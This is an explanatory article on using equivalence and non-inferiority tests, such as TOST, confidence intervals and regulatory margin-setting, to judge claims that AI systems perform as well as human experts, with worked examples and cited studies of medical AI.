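# Equivalence and non-inferiority testing for claims that AI judges as well as people

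## What it means to claim that an AI judges as well as people

Equivalence and non-inferiority tests are statistical methods for showing that two things differ by too little to matter. Medicine has long used them, for example to show that a generic drug works like the original. They are also relevant to parity claims, which are common in research on artificial intelligence. Researchers make a parity claim when they give the same judgment task to an AI system and to people, such as reading X-rays, grading essays, labelling text or forecasting events, and conclude that the system does it about as well as the people do. They usually support the claim with a statistical test that found no significant difference, but such a test cannot show that the two perform about equally well.

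### What the ordinary test measures

Suppose an AI system judges 80 of 100 cases correctly, and people judge 86 of another 100 correctly. The difference, AI score minus human score, is −6 percentage points. A different sample of 200 cases would have produced somewhat different scores, so the researchers need a way to tell a real difference in ability from chance.

The ordinary test assumes the *null hypothesis*, which here is that the AI and the people are equally accurate over all cases of this kind. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the data if that assumption, and every other assumption behind the calculation, were true. In the example p is about 0.26, so two equally accurate judges would end up six or more points apart, in either direction, in about one in four such studies. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when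 p is below 0.05, so here they would report "no significant difference".

Many people think p is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. This is wrong because the calculation of p already assumes that the hypothesis is true (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret such statistics, with more than 15,000 participants. It found misunderstandings in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods, and this misreading of p was among the most common.

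A *confidence interval* is more informative. The 95% interval contains every hypothetical difference for which the data would give a p-value above 0.05. If researchers ran many studies and their assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals they built this way would contain the true difference. In the example, the interval runs from about −16 to +4. It includes zero, so the result is not significant, but the study has also not ruled out that the AI gets about 16 more cases in every hundred wrong. The data fit the observed difference of −6 best, and they fit a true difference of −12 just as well as they fit zero, because both are 6 points away from −6.

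*Statistical power* is the probability, before the study begins, that the test will give a significant result if a difference of a stated size exists. If people really were right 86% of the time and the AI 80%, a study with 100 cases on each side would detect the gap about one time in five. Raising that to four times in five, a common target, would take a little over 600 cases on each side. The same two percentages lead to very different verdicts as the study grows:

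| Cases on each side | AI correct | People correct | p-value | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 43 | 0.42 | −21 to +9 |
| 100 | 80 | 86 | 0.26 | −16 to +4 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 860 | 0.0004 | −9 to −3 |

Kummervold, Johnsen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the groups more alike. A researcher who wants to report "no significant difference" therefore has an incentive to run a small study.

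### Why "no significant difference" is not sameness

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) is the classic one-page warning against treating a non-significant difference as proof of no difference. Its main example is a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure in patients bleeding from enlarged veins. The investigators calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if a difference worth caring about existed, the same chance that the 0.05 threshold allows when no difference exists. They nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed cure rates up to 20 points apart. Altman and Bland also show that non-significant results can hide a real benefit. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment after a heart attack gave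 significant results, and it took a pooled analysis to show that the treatment cut deaths by 22%.

The practice continued after the note. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, coded 599 articles from ten journals and estimated that 76% to 85% of psychology articles discussing a non-significant finding treated it as the absence of an effect. Only 4% to 8% raised the possibility that the effect existed and the study had failed to detect it. Researchers who set out to show that one thing is no worse than another make the same mistake. Kummervold and colleagues collected 16 telemedicine studies that were described as non-inferiority studies by the researchers who ran them, and in seven of these the researchers had only tested for a difference and failed to find one.

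Some published comparisons of AI with people closely resemble the invented example. Takita, Kabata and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, pooled studies published up to June 2024 and reported no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy between generative AI and physicians (p = 0.10). The physicians were 9.9 percentage points more accurate, and the confidence interval ran from a 22-point deficit for the AI to a 2-point advantage. For non-expert physicians p was 0.93, but the interval extended about 15 points in each direction, so even this result did not show that the two were equally accurate. Takita and colleagues nonetheless described several models as performing similarly to non-experts, and suggested that AI might be useful where medical resources are scarce. The models are long out of date, so the figures are of little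 use for judging AI today, but inferring similar performance from a non-significant difference would be just as unsound with newer models.

The same error can hide an AI's advantage. *Clinical validation of an artificial intelligence algorithm for classifying tuberculosis* (de Camargo, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) compared software for reading chest X-rays with a mixed group of physicians. On the eight images that showed a collapsed lung, the software caught seven and the physicians two. De Camargo and colleagues included this among the results they called "statistically equivalent". Eight images are too few to settle much, but a gap of 62 percentage points does not support a claim of equivalence.

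Some recent papers handle non-significant results properly. *Comparative Performance of Multimodal and Unimodal Large Language Models* compared AI models with nine physicians on 25 questions about aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. The study had roughly 15% to 25% power to detect a 10-point gap, and the paper advises readers to treat non-significant results as inconclusive. *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians* gives the same warning, with power of 22%. Greenland and colleagues would still ask for the confidence interval, because a power figure calculated afterwards does not show which differences are compatible with the data.

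Conversely, a very large study can make a trivial difference statistically significant. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) therefore separates "no evidence of a difference" from "evidence of no meaningful difference". Showing the latter requires deciding beforehand how large a difference is meaningful.

### What a complete parity claim names

A reader can check the claim that "the AI was as accurate as doctors" only if the researchers state the task, the cases, the score, the reference standard (the answer they take as correct), the reference group (the people they compare the AI with), the margin, and the number of comparisons they made.

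Whether software appears to match specialists can depend on the cases and the score, as a study of veterinary X-rays shows. Ndiaye, Cramton and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, compared commercial software with 11 specialists on 50 sets of dog and cat X-rays. About 84% of the individual findings were normal, so a reader who called everything normal would have scored about 84%. The median specialist scored about 87% and the best 91%, which left little room for anyone to stand out. The software matched one specialist on accuracy (90.2% against 89.8%) but not on sensitivity, the share of real abnormalities that a reader detects (69% against 78%). Ndiaye and colleagues also found p = 0.0561 for the comparison with the best radiologist and concluded that the software was "no less accurate than any radiologist". A p-value so close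 to the 0.05 threshold is, if anything, weak evidence of a difference.

The reference group needs more description than a job title, because working conditions strongly affect human scores. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, had 153 people answer questions about images. In the main experiment, people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 67% of the time, while people who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked were right 81% of the time. Of the same 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the hurried condition and six beat those in the unhurried one. Kang and colleagues also audited 101 reports introducing benchmarks (standard test sets) of this type. About half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without saying how many people had produced it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what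 AI models can do in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, how much time they had and what resources they could use.

The *margin*, written Δ, is the largest difference the researchers would accept as unimportant. In the invented study, the result would count as a success with a margin of 20 points but not with a margin of 10, so the researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive. De Camargo and colleagues compared physicians and software on 11 labels with five measures each, which gave 55 chances for one side to come out ahead by luck.

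### The people compared and the answers taken as correct

The reference group and the reference standard are easy to confuse because both often consist of doctors. In the chest X-ray study they were different people. The reference group was 27 physicians, about half of them radiology residents and the rest mostly from other specialties. The reference standard came from six thoracic radiologists. Two of them read each image, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The physicians and the software were both scored against this standard.

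When the same people supply both the reference answers and the judgments that the AI's are compared with, the comparison favors the people. If three doctors each judge 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, and their majority vote is used as the reference answer, each doctor will agree with it 84% of the time, because each has a vote in it. An AI that is also right on 80% of cases, with mistakes independent of theirs, but has no vote will agree with it only 74% of the time. The AI will therefore appear ten points worse than the doctors, although it is equally accurate.

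Giving the AI a vote on the correct answer biases the result in its favour. Radiologists call this incorporation bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that a test's accuracy comes out too high when the test is part of the reference standard used to evaluate it. Ndiaye and colleagues took the majority finding as correct and counted the software as one of the observers. With five or six radiologists on a typical case, the software's vote could break a tie. In a commentary under the same title, Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025) called this circular. They added that the radiologists' consensus would have been an imperfect standard even without the software, since nobody checked it against surgery, pathology or the later course of the illness. A specialist who spotted a lesion that the others missed would have been scored as wrong.

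Separating the two groups does not solve that last problem if both look at the same image and miss what it doesn't show. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) examined 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the correct answer came from people reading the same image, or its origin was unclear. In one series of human jaws that researchers could check under a microscope, a single digital X-ray view revealed only 27% of the diseased sites. One commercial product detected 92.3% of lesions when the standard was a consensus of people reading the same images, and 47.9% when it was a three-dimensional scan read blind. The higher figure measures agreement with human readers, though Alkhattab and Bokhary offer the pair as an illustration, not a controlled comparison.

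### Better, not worse, or interchangeable

"As good as" can mean that the AI is better than the people, that it is at most slightly worse, by less than Δ, or that it is interchangeable with them, so that replacing a person with the AI would leave the judgments essentially unchanged. Each claim needs its own formal test, and the invented study supports none of them unless its margin is very generous.

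An AI with the same average score as a person may not be interchangeable with that person, because the two may fail on different cases. In the image experiment, each of the 20 models correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that most people got wrong under the best viewing conditions, but also missed questions that people found easy. Where no outside standard exists, researchers can test whether the AI agrees with experts as closely as the experts agree with one another. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) examines such tests for software that detects seizures in newborn babies.

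The right question to ask depends on how the AI will be used. If it replaces people to save money or time, it is enough that the AI is not worse by more than Δ, because the savings can justify a small loss of accuracy. If it replaces people in a safety-critical task, it should be better than they are, because the people harmed by extra errors may get nothing in return. If it simulates human opinion, it should be interchangeable with the people it stands for, because an answer they would not have given is a mistake even if it is wiser.

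The first two uses are not sharply distinct, and the choice of margin can reflect part of the difference between them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), on automated decision systems, sets a margin of 2 points for accuracy and advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a human review. It also treats "no difference detected" as a separate verdict from equivalence. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), which uses simulated users to test companion chatbots, likewise labels a comparison "undetermined" when the data establish neither a difference larger than the margin nor equivalence within it.

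## How non-inferiority and equivalence tests work

Non-inferiority and equivalence tests take as their null hypothesis that an important difference exists, rather than that there is no difference, as an ordinary test does. Researchers who want to claim parity have to reject that hypothesis, which is harder with a small study.

Let D be the true difference in accuracy, the AI's minus the people's, over all cases of the kind in question. Penn State's course *Statistical Inference* gives the hypotheses for equivalence and non-inferiority as shown here, with the superiority test added for contrast.

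| Test | Null hypothesis | Claim after rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | D = 0 | The AI and the people differ |
| Non-inferiority | D ≤ −Δ | The AI is better, equal, or worse by less than Δ |
| Equivalence | D ≤ −Δ or D ≥ Δ | The two differ by less than Δ in either direction |

### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test comes from the regulation of generic drugs, whose makers must show that the body absorbs a copy about as well as the original. In the 1980s many statisticians tested for a difference, found none, and then checked that the study would probably have detected an important one. Schuirmann (1987), who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), compared this approach with the method now known as TOST in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*.

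TOST splits the equivalence hypothesis in two. A *lower test* tries to reject the hypothesis that the AI is worse by Δ or more, and an *upper test* tries to reject the hypothesis that it is better by Δ or more. Take the invented study at its largest size, with 800 of 1,000 cases right for the AI and 860 of another 1,000 for the people, and set Δ at 10 points. The observed difference d is −6 points. Its standard error (SE), the typical size of the chance error in d, is about 1.67 points. Each test measures how many standard errors lie between d and one edge of the margin:

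- lower test: (d + Δ) / SE = (−6 + 10) / 1.67 ≈ 2.4, which gives p ≈ 0.008
- upper test: (Δ − d) / SE = (10 + 6) / 1.67 ≈ 9.6, which gives a p-value close to zero

The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two tests' p-values, here 0.008. A non-inferiority test uses only the lower test. Schuirmann took the p-values from the t distribution because the study measured blood levels, whose spread had to be estimated from a few volunteers. With accuracy rates and hundreds of cases, the normal distribution gives nearly the same p-values.

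TOST uses the larger p-value because both halves of the claim have to hold. Schuirmann illustrates this with a rival procedure that used the difference between the two p-values instead. For a study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which could rule out neither a large deficit nor a large advantage, the rival procedure gives 0.04, which leads to a conclusion of equivalence, whereas TOST gives 0.44.

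A confidence interval gives the same result. Equivalence holds at level α exactly when the 100(1 − 2α)% interval for D lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. In the example, this is the 95% interval (−9.3 to −2.7) when α is 0.025 and the 90% interval (−8.8 to −3.2) when α is 0.05, and both lie inside the margin. Statistical software can print this interval beside the usual one, as SAS's *TOST Equivalence Test* documentation describes, so readers have to check which one a paper has compared with the margin.

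TOST doesn't need a stricter threshold for running two tests, because it declares equivalence only when both succeed. Suppose the AI is worse by 10 points or more. A false finding of equivalence then requires the lower test to reject wrongly, which happens at most 2.5% of the time at α = 0.025. The upper test must also reject, so the overall error rate can't exceed 2.5%. The same argument applies to an AI that is better by 10 points or more, and because no AI can be both, the two error rates don't add up. ICH E9, the international guideline on trial statistics that the FDA issued in 1998, gives this as its reason for accepting two uncorrected tests. The statistician Roger Berger calls TOST an intersection-union test, and points out in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (2014) that the similarly named union-intersection test, where one rejection is enough,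 does need a stricter threshold for each test.

TOST is conservative when a study is imprecise. In Schuirmann's calculations, the true risk of falsely declaring equivalence never exceeded α, and it fell well below α in the least precise studies. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in equivalence testing* (2019) attributes this to studies where one of the two tests wrongly rejects but the other does not, which prevents the false claim. TOST also has low power in imprecise studies. When the margin was only about two standard errors on each side of zero, Schuirmann found that two identical products had slightly less than a 25% chance of passing. A study with 100 cases per group, 85% accuracy and a margin of 10 points is about that imprecise. *Optimal testing of equivalence hypotheses* notes that statisticians have proposed more powerful tests for this reason, but that TOST is optimal in very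 large samples when the margin stays fixed.

One possible rule is to claim equivalence when an ordinary test is non-significant and the study had 80% power to detect a difference of Δ. Schuirmann found that this rule can favor imprecise studies. Suppose that Δ is 20 units, the observed difference d is 10 and the study is small. With a standard error of 6, the ordinary test finds no significant difference and the estimated power exceeds 80%, so the study meets the rule for equivalence. With a standard error of 2, the data are much stronger evidence that the true difference is inside the margin, but the ordinary test is now significant, so the study fails the rule. TOST gives the opposite result in each case. The power rule's worst-case risk of a false finding of equivalence also depends on study size. It rose from 6% in small studies to 12% in larger ones, and it approaches 20% in still larger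 ones.

### Why some fields use 90% intervals and others 95%

The 90% and 95% intervals allow different risks of a false claim. For generic drugs, the FDA's 2024 edition of the international guideline M13A requires the 90% interval for the ratio of average blood levels to lie between 80.00% and 125.00%, which allows a 5% error rate in each one-sided test. These limits treat the two products alike, since 125% is 1 divided by 80%. For non-inferiority trials of new drugs, the FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) uses the 95% interval, which allows a 2.5% error rate, because of the harm in wrongly concluding that a drug works. The 2.5% also matches ordinary superiority tests, which split a 5% error rate between the two directions.

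The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) calls for 95% intervals in equivalence comparisons as well, but it does not cover generic-drug bioequivalence. AI researchers don't have to follow either convention, and the choice can determine whether a study passes. At a margin of 9 points, the invented study passes with the 90% interval, which ends at −8.8, and fails with the 95% interval, which ends at −9.3. Researchers should therefore set both the error rate and Δ in advance.

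### Significantly worse and still non-inferior

The 95% interval from −9.3 to −2.7 excludes zero, so the AI is significantly less accurate than the people. The interval also lies entirely above −10, so the AI is non-inferior at a margin of 10 points, and because it lies below +10 as well, the AI is equivalent at that margin. These conclusions are compatible because they compare the same interval with different values. The interval puts the AI's extra errors at about 3 to 9 per hundred cases, which is within the 10 that whoever set the margin had agreed to tolerate. A reader who finds the word "equivalent" absurd here is objecting to the margin, which needs its own justification. Schuirmann wrote that it should be set by medical and pharmaceutical experts, "not by the statistician!"

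The FDA illustrates this outcome with a drug that meets the non-inferiority standard even though the data show it is inferior to its comparator. The agency warns that a successful non-inferiority trial will rarely justify calling two drugs "equivalent" or "similar". The same caution applies to AI. The AI in the invented study can accurately be called "non-inferior at a margin of 10 points", but it would be false to call it "as accurate as people".

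The same data can lead to a different verdict if the margin changes. The whole interval is below zero, so the people are better than the AI. With a margin of 5 points, the interval straddles −5, so the study doesn't show whether the gap is small enough to accept. With a margin of 2 points, the whole interval is below −2, so the AI is worse by more than the researchers can accept. The table lists the possible verdicts, with example intervals for a margin of 10 points.

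| 95% interval for AI minus human | Example (points) | Ordinary test | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely above +Δ | +11 to +18 | AI better | Shown | Ruled out |
| Above 0, across +Δ | +4 to +13 | AI better | Shown | Undecided |
| Between 0 and +Δ | +2 to +8 | AI better | Shown | Shown |
| Across 0, inside both margins | −4 to +5 | No significant difference | Shown | Shown |
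| Across 0 and +Δ, above −Δ | −3 to +12 | No significant difference | Shown | Undecided |
| Between −Δ and 0 | −9.3 to −2.7 | AI worse | Shown | Shown |
| Across 0 and −Δ | −16 to +4 | No significant difference | Undecided | Undecided |
| Below 0, across −Δ | −14 to −3 | AI worse | Undecided | Undecided |
| Entirely below −Δ | −18 to −12 | AI worse | Ruled out | Ruled out |

"No significant difference" means something different in each of the three rows where it appears, and only one of those rows supports a claim of equivalence. In the rows where the AI is better, researchers can claim superiority as well as non-inferiority if they planned both tests beforehand. An AI that fails a non-inferiority test may still be non-inferior, and a larger study could show it.

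Inconclusive results are common when margins are tight. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a study of how researchers measure a language model's confidence, applied TOST to three pairs of measurement methods on 198 difficult science questions. The margin was 0.015 on the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, the interval excluded zero, which showed the direction of the difference but not whether it was large enough to matter.

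### How many cases a study needs

For two separate groups of cases, the number needed in each group for a non-inferiority test is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [a(1 − a) + h(1 − h)] / (Δ + a − h)²

where a and h are the true accuracies of the AI and the people, z₁ depends on the error rate and z₂ on the power. For a one-sided error of 0.025, z₁ is 1.96, and for 90% power z₂ is 1.28, so the first factor is about 10.51. If both sides are right 85% of the time, the second factor is 0.85 × 0.15 twice over, or 0.255. With a margin of 10 points the denominator is 0.01, and n comes to about 268.

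If the two judges are equally accurate, the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the sample size, as the middle column shows. The last column gives the sample size needed if the AI is actually 2 points worse.

| Margin Δ | Cases per group, both 85% accurate | Cases per group, AI 83%, people 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 268 | 441 |
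| 5 points | 1,072 | 3,136 |
| 3 points | 2,978 | about 28,200 |

The last column matters because researchers usually plan for a true difference of zero. The FDA's edition of ICH E9 warns that this makes the sample too small if the new treatment is slightly worse. For example, a study with 1,072 cases per group and a 5-point margin, planned for 90% power assuming no true difference, has only about 47% power if the AI is really 2 points behind, a deficit the researchers said they would accept. As the true deficit approaches the margin, the number of cases required grows without limit.

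An equivalence test needs more cases than a non-inferiority test because it has to exclude a large advantage as well as a large deficit. For two equally accurate judges, a margin of 5 points and the same error rate in each one-sided test, the number rises from 1,072 to about 1,326 per group. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but several images from one patient carry less information than the same number from different patients.

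### When both judge the same cases

In most comparisons of AI with people, both sides judge the same cases. Drug researchers do something similar in crossover trials, where each volunteer takes both products in turn. According to ICH E9, this design can sharply reduce the number of subjects needed, because each one acts as their own control. Schuirmann's calculations assumed a crossover trial.

Suppose the AI and the people had judged the same 1,000 cases, with these results:

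| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 750 | 50 |
| AI wrong | 110 | 90 |

The totals are the familiar 800 and 860. The 840 cases that both got right or both got wrong contribute nothing to the difference. All of it comes from the 160 *discordant* cases, where one side was right and the other wrong: 50 minus 110, divided by 1,000, is −6 points. The standard error depends on the share of discordant cases, here 0.16:

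SE = √[(discordant share − d²) / n] = √[(0.16 − 0.0036) / 1,000] ≈ 1.25 points

The 95% interval narrows from (−9.3, −2.7) to about (−8.5, −3.5) because the AI and the people tend to err on the same cases. If their errors had been independent, about 284 cases would have been discordant and the standard error would have been 1.67 points, the same as with separate groups.

In a paired study, the discordant share replaces the second factor in the sample-size formula. With two equally accurate judges, a margin of 5 points and 15% discordant cases, the study needs about 631 cases, instead of 2,144 divided between two groups. Even if the judges' errors were independent, it would need only 1,072, because both sides judge every case.

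Researchers who collect paired data but analyse them as separate groups lose this precision, and may find "no significant difference" for that reason alone. In a study one-fifth the size, with 200 cases, suppose the AI alone gets 10 right and the people alone get 22 right. The ordinary test for separate groups gives p = 0.11, while McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, gives p ≈ 0.03 for the same answers. In a non-inferiority test, though, the wrong analysis usually makes non-inferiority harder to show, because the wider interval is more likely to cross −Δ.

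Cases on which both sides agree still count toward the total, which determines how many extra errors the AI may make. A margin of 5 points allows extra errors equal to 5% of all cases.

### Why careless studies find sameness

Careless work tends to hide differences, which hurts researchers trying to show superiority but helps those trying to show non-inferiority or equivalence. The FDA says that "sloppiness" can produce a false finding of non-inferiority and that correcting for it afterwards is usually impossible. The European Medicines Agency adds that even unsystematic flaws can produce such a false finding.

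Noisy scoring is one example. Suppose the cases in the unpaired 1,000-case study are yes-or-no questions and one in five of the reference answers is wrong at random. The AI's measured accuracy falls from 80% to 68% and the people's from 86% to 71.6%, because wherever the reference answer is wrong, a correct judgment counts as an error and a mistaken one counts as correct. The gap shrinks from 6 points to 3.6, and the interval becomes about −7.6 to +0.4. The AI is no longer significantly worse, and it is now non-inferior at a margin of 8 points, a test it would have failed with clean answers. The noise widened the interval a little but shifted it towards zero by more.

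Easy cases also make the test easier to pass. Adding 1,000 cases to each group that neither side gets wrong raises the AI's score to 90% and people's to 93%. The interval for the difference is now about −4.7 to −1.3 points, so the AI passes at a margin of 5 points, although neither side's ability has changed. A study like this has little *assay sensitivity*, the ability to detect a real difference if one exists.

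Careless human raters can make a less accurate AI look better than people, not just equal to them. If the people in the invented study flipped a coin on one case in five, they would score about 79%, and the AI, at 80%, would appear slightly better.

Trial statisticians usually analyse patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they never took the drug. This is the cautious choice in a superiority trial, but the FDA notes that it may not be in a non-inferiority trial, because patients who don't take their assigned treatment make the groups more alike, which can make a worse treatment look non-inferior. The same could happen in a trial where clinicians in the AI group often overrule the software, since the trial would then largely compare clinicians with clinicians.

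A bias towards sameness can work against the AI. The European Medicines Agency points out that if the new treatment is better, the bias understates its advantage and makes the test stricter. But nobody knows beforehand which treatment is better, and the risk of a false finding of non-inferiority is usually greatest when the new one is worse. In its draft, the agency therefore expects researchers to choose their methods with the possibility of a worse treatment in mind.

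In medicine, the most direct safeguard against a trial that can't detect real differences is a third group that receives a placebo. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo by about as much as it did in earlier trials, something is wrong with the trial, and a finding that the new drug is similar to the established one means little. A study of AI could include a group known to be less skilled, such as first-year trainees alongside specialists. If the study can't distinguish the trainees from the specialists, its finding that the AI matches the specialists also means little.

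### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods are the main alternative to TOST. Researchers start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for D expressing their beliefs before the study, and update it with the data to get a *posterior* distribution. They call the range from −Δ to Δ the *region of practical equivalence*. Commonly, they accept equivalence if the 95% most credible values of D all lie inside the region, reject it if all of them lie outside, and otherwise withhold judgment.

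With a flat prior, which favours no value of D over another, the 1,000-case study gives nearly the same interval as before, −9.3 to −2.7, and so the same conclusion at 10 points. The posterior also gives the probability that the two accuracies differ by less than a given margin, which TOST does not. That probability is about 99% for 10 points and about 28% for 5. Many readers misread p-values as probabilities of this kind, so the Bayesian answer is closer to what they want to know.

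The prior can decide the outcome when data are scarce. In the 100-case study, a flat prior gives a probability of about 78% that the difference is under 10 points, so the result is inconclusive. If the researchers instead start out 95% sure that D lies within 10 points of zero, the probability rises to about 98%, the credible interval shrinks to roughly −9.95 to +4.3, and the result barely meets the rule for equivalence. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, which almost assumed equivalence. The rule also doesn't limit how often a study will falsely declare equivalence, as TOST does through α, so researchers who need that guarantee have to check it by simulation. Researchers also still have to justify Δ.

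*Bayes factors* measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The software package *baymedr* (2019) calculates them for superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority designs. Many Bayes factors compare "some difference" with "exactly none", so researchers need to be clear about which hypotheses they are comparing. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of statistical practice, Patra and Jha (2026) stress that evidence for an effect of exactly zero is different from evidence that the effect is negligible. An AI and a group of doctors are very unlikely to be exactly equally accurate, so a parity claim needs a Bayes factor that tests whether the difference between them is within a chosen margin.

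Lindley's *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials* (1998) argues that bioequivalence calls for a decision, not only an inference. Researchers should specify the losses from accepting a poor substitute and from rejecting a good one, then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. Lindley worked through a simple trial and got a result seriously different from that of the usual significance tests. Applied to AI, this approach would require people who want to replace human judges to assign a loss to each extra error. A margin also implies such a loss, though researchers who pick a round number may never have worked it out.

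## How margins are chosen, and what goes wrong when they are too wide

The same data can pass a non-inferiority test at one margin and fail it at another, so whoever chooses the margin can decide the outcome. Drug regulators have a detailed method for choosing the margin, which begins with how much better the established treatment is than no treatment, because a margin wider than that would let a useless drug pass.

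### M1 and M2

Researchers usually run a non-inferiority trial because giving some patients a placebo would be unethical. They compare the new drug with an established one, so the trial alone can't show that either drug works. That evidence has to come from earlier trials. ICH E10, the international guideline on control groups, bases the margin on statistical reasoning and clinical judgment, and the FDA defines a separate margin for each. *M1* is the full effect over placebo that researchers can assume the established drug has in the new trial. *M2* is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept.

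To find M1, researchers pool the earlier placebo trials, calculate the 95% confidence interval for the established drug's effect, and take the end of the interval closest to zero. They decide what fraction of M1 the new drug must keep, and the rest is M2. The new drug succeeds if the new trial's 95% interval rules out a loss of M2 or more. Statisticians call this the fixed-margin method, or the 95%-95% method after its two intervals.

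The FDA illustrates this choice of margin with reteplase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks. Earlier trials had shown that the established drug, streptokinase, cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points, which became M1. Any new drug had to keep at least half of M1, so M2 was 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate that large relative to streptokinase, and the FDA approved the drug.

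The FDA's second example is a drug that failed the test. In six placebo trials, warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, cut the rate of strokes and related events to about 36% of the placebo rate, or 53% at the upper end of the confidence interval. On that cautious estimate, going without warfarin multiplies the event rate by 1/0.527, or about 1.9, which is M1. Keeping half of the effect on a logarithmic scale gives an M2 of about 1.38. In a trial of a newer drug, ximelagatran, the event rate was 1.39 times the rate on warfarin, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The interval includes 1, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but it extends beyond 1.9, so the trial had not ruled out that ximelagatran had no effect.

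If a trial fails to rule out a loss of M1, the FDA sees no assurance that the drug works. It may accept a near miss on M2, for example if the trial shows that the drug keeps 48% of the effect instead of 50%. M2 can never be larger than M1, even if doctors would regard a bigger loss as unimportant. Sometimes past trials don't support any margin. Six large trials tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack, and in the largest of them more patients died on aspirin than on placebo. The pooled interval includes the possibility that aspirin has no effect, so the FDA concludes that researchers cannot use aspirin as the comparator in a non-inferiority trial of deaths.

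The FDA's 2016 guidance is still current. The European Medicines Agency closed consultation on a draft guideline in May 2026, and the final version will replace one from 2005. The draft keeps the fixed-margin method but separates two aims that can be confused when there is only one margin. The first is to show that the new drug beats placebo, and the second is to show that it is not unacceptably worse for patients than the established drug. The second aim usually needs a narrower margin.

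### Guessing as the placebo

In a study of judgment, the counterpart of a placebo is a strategy that requires no judgment, such as always giving the most common answer. Suppose experts get 84% of cases right and this strategy gets 70% right. The experts' advantage is 14 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 18, so M1 is the lower end, 10 points. If the AI must keep at least half of M1, M2 is 5 points.

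Researchers who skip this calculation and use a 10-point margin, a common choice, have set the margin equal to M1. An AI that is 9.5 points less accurate than the experts falls within that margin. If the experts' true advantage over guessing is 10 points, that AI beats guessing by half a point. If their advantage in the new study is only 9 points, the AI is worse than guessing, but researchers can still label it "non-inferior to experts".

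The table shows what different margins require, assuming an expert advantage of 10 points. The last column gives the approximate number of cases needed for 90% power if the AI and the experts are equally accurate and judge separate cases.

| Margin | Share of the experts' advantage the AI must keep | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | More than 0% | 280 |
| 5 points | More than 50% | 1,130 |
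| 4 points | More than 60% | 1,770 |
| 2 points | More than 80% | 7,060 |

The advantage of experts over guessing can be very small. In the study of veterinary X-rays by Ndiaye and colleagues, the median specialist scored only about 3 points more than a reader who called every finding normal would have, before any allowance for uncertainty. With a margin of 5 points and enough cases, a program that called everything normal would be non-inferior to the median specialist. Part of the problem is the score, since the same program would detect no abnormalities and its sensitivity would be far below the specialists'. Researchers therefore need to calculate M1 for the score they will use, and an M1 close to zero suggests that they should use a different one.

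They also need a guessing baseline that is hard to beat. In a yes-or-no task, always giving the most common answer is a fair stand-in for placebo. In forecasting, the natural choice is the past frequency of similar events, and in essay grading it might be a formula based on length. If a simple formula comes close to the experts' scores, an AI that matches the experts may have learned little more than the formula.

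M1 is only an upper limit on M2, which has to be based on the consequences of the extra errors. Keeping half of the advantage can still be far too lenient. The European Medicines Agency warns that a large effect over placebo doesn't make a large loss acceptable. Suppose guessing scores 50% on a task and experts score 99%, with M1 at 47 points. Half of that is 23.5 points, so an AI that got 24 cases in 100 wrong could pass against experts who get one wrong.

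### When the past is a poor guide

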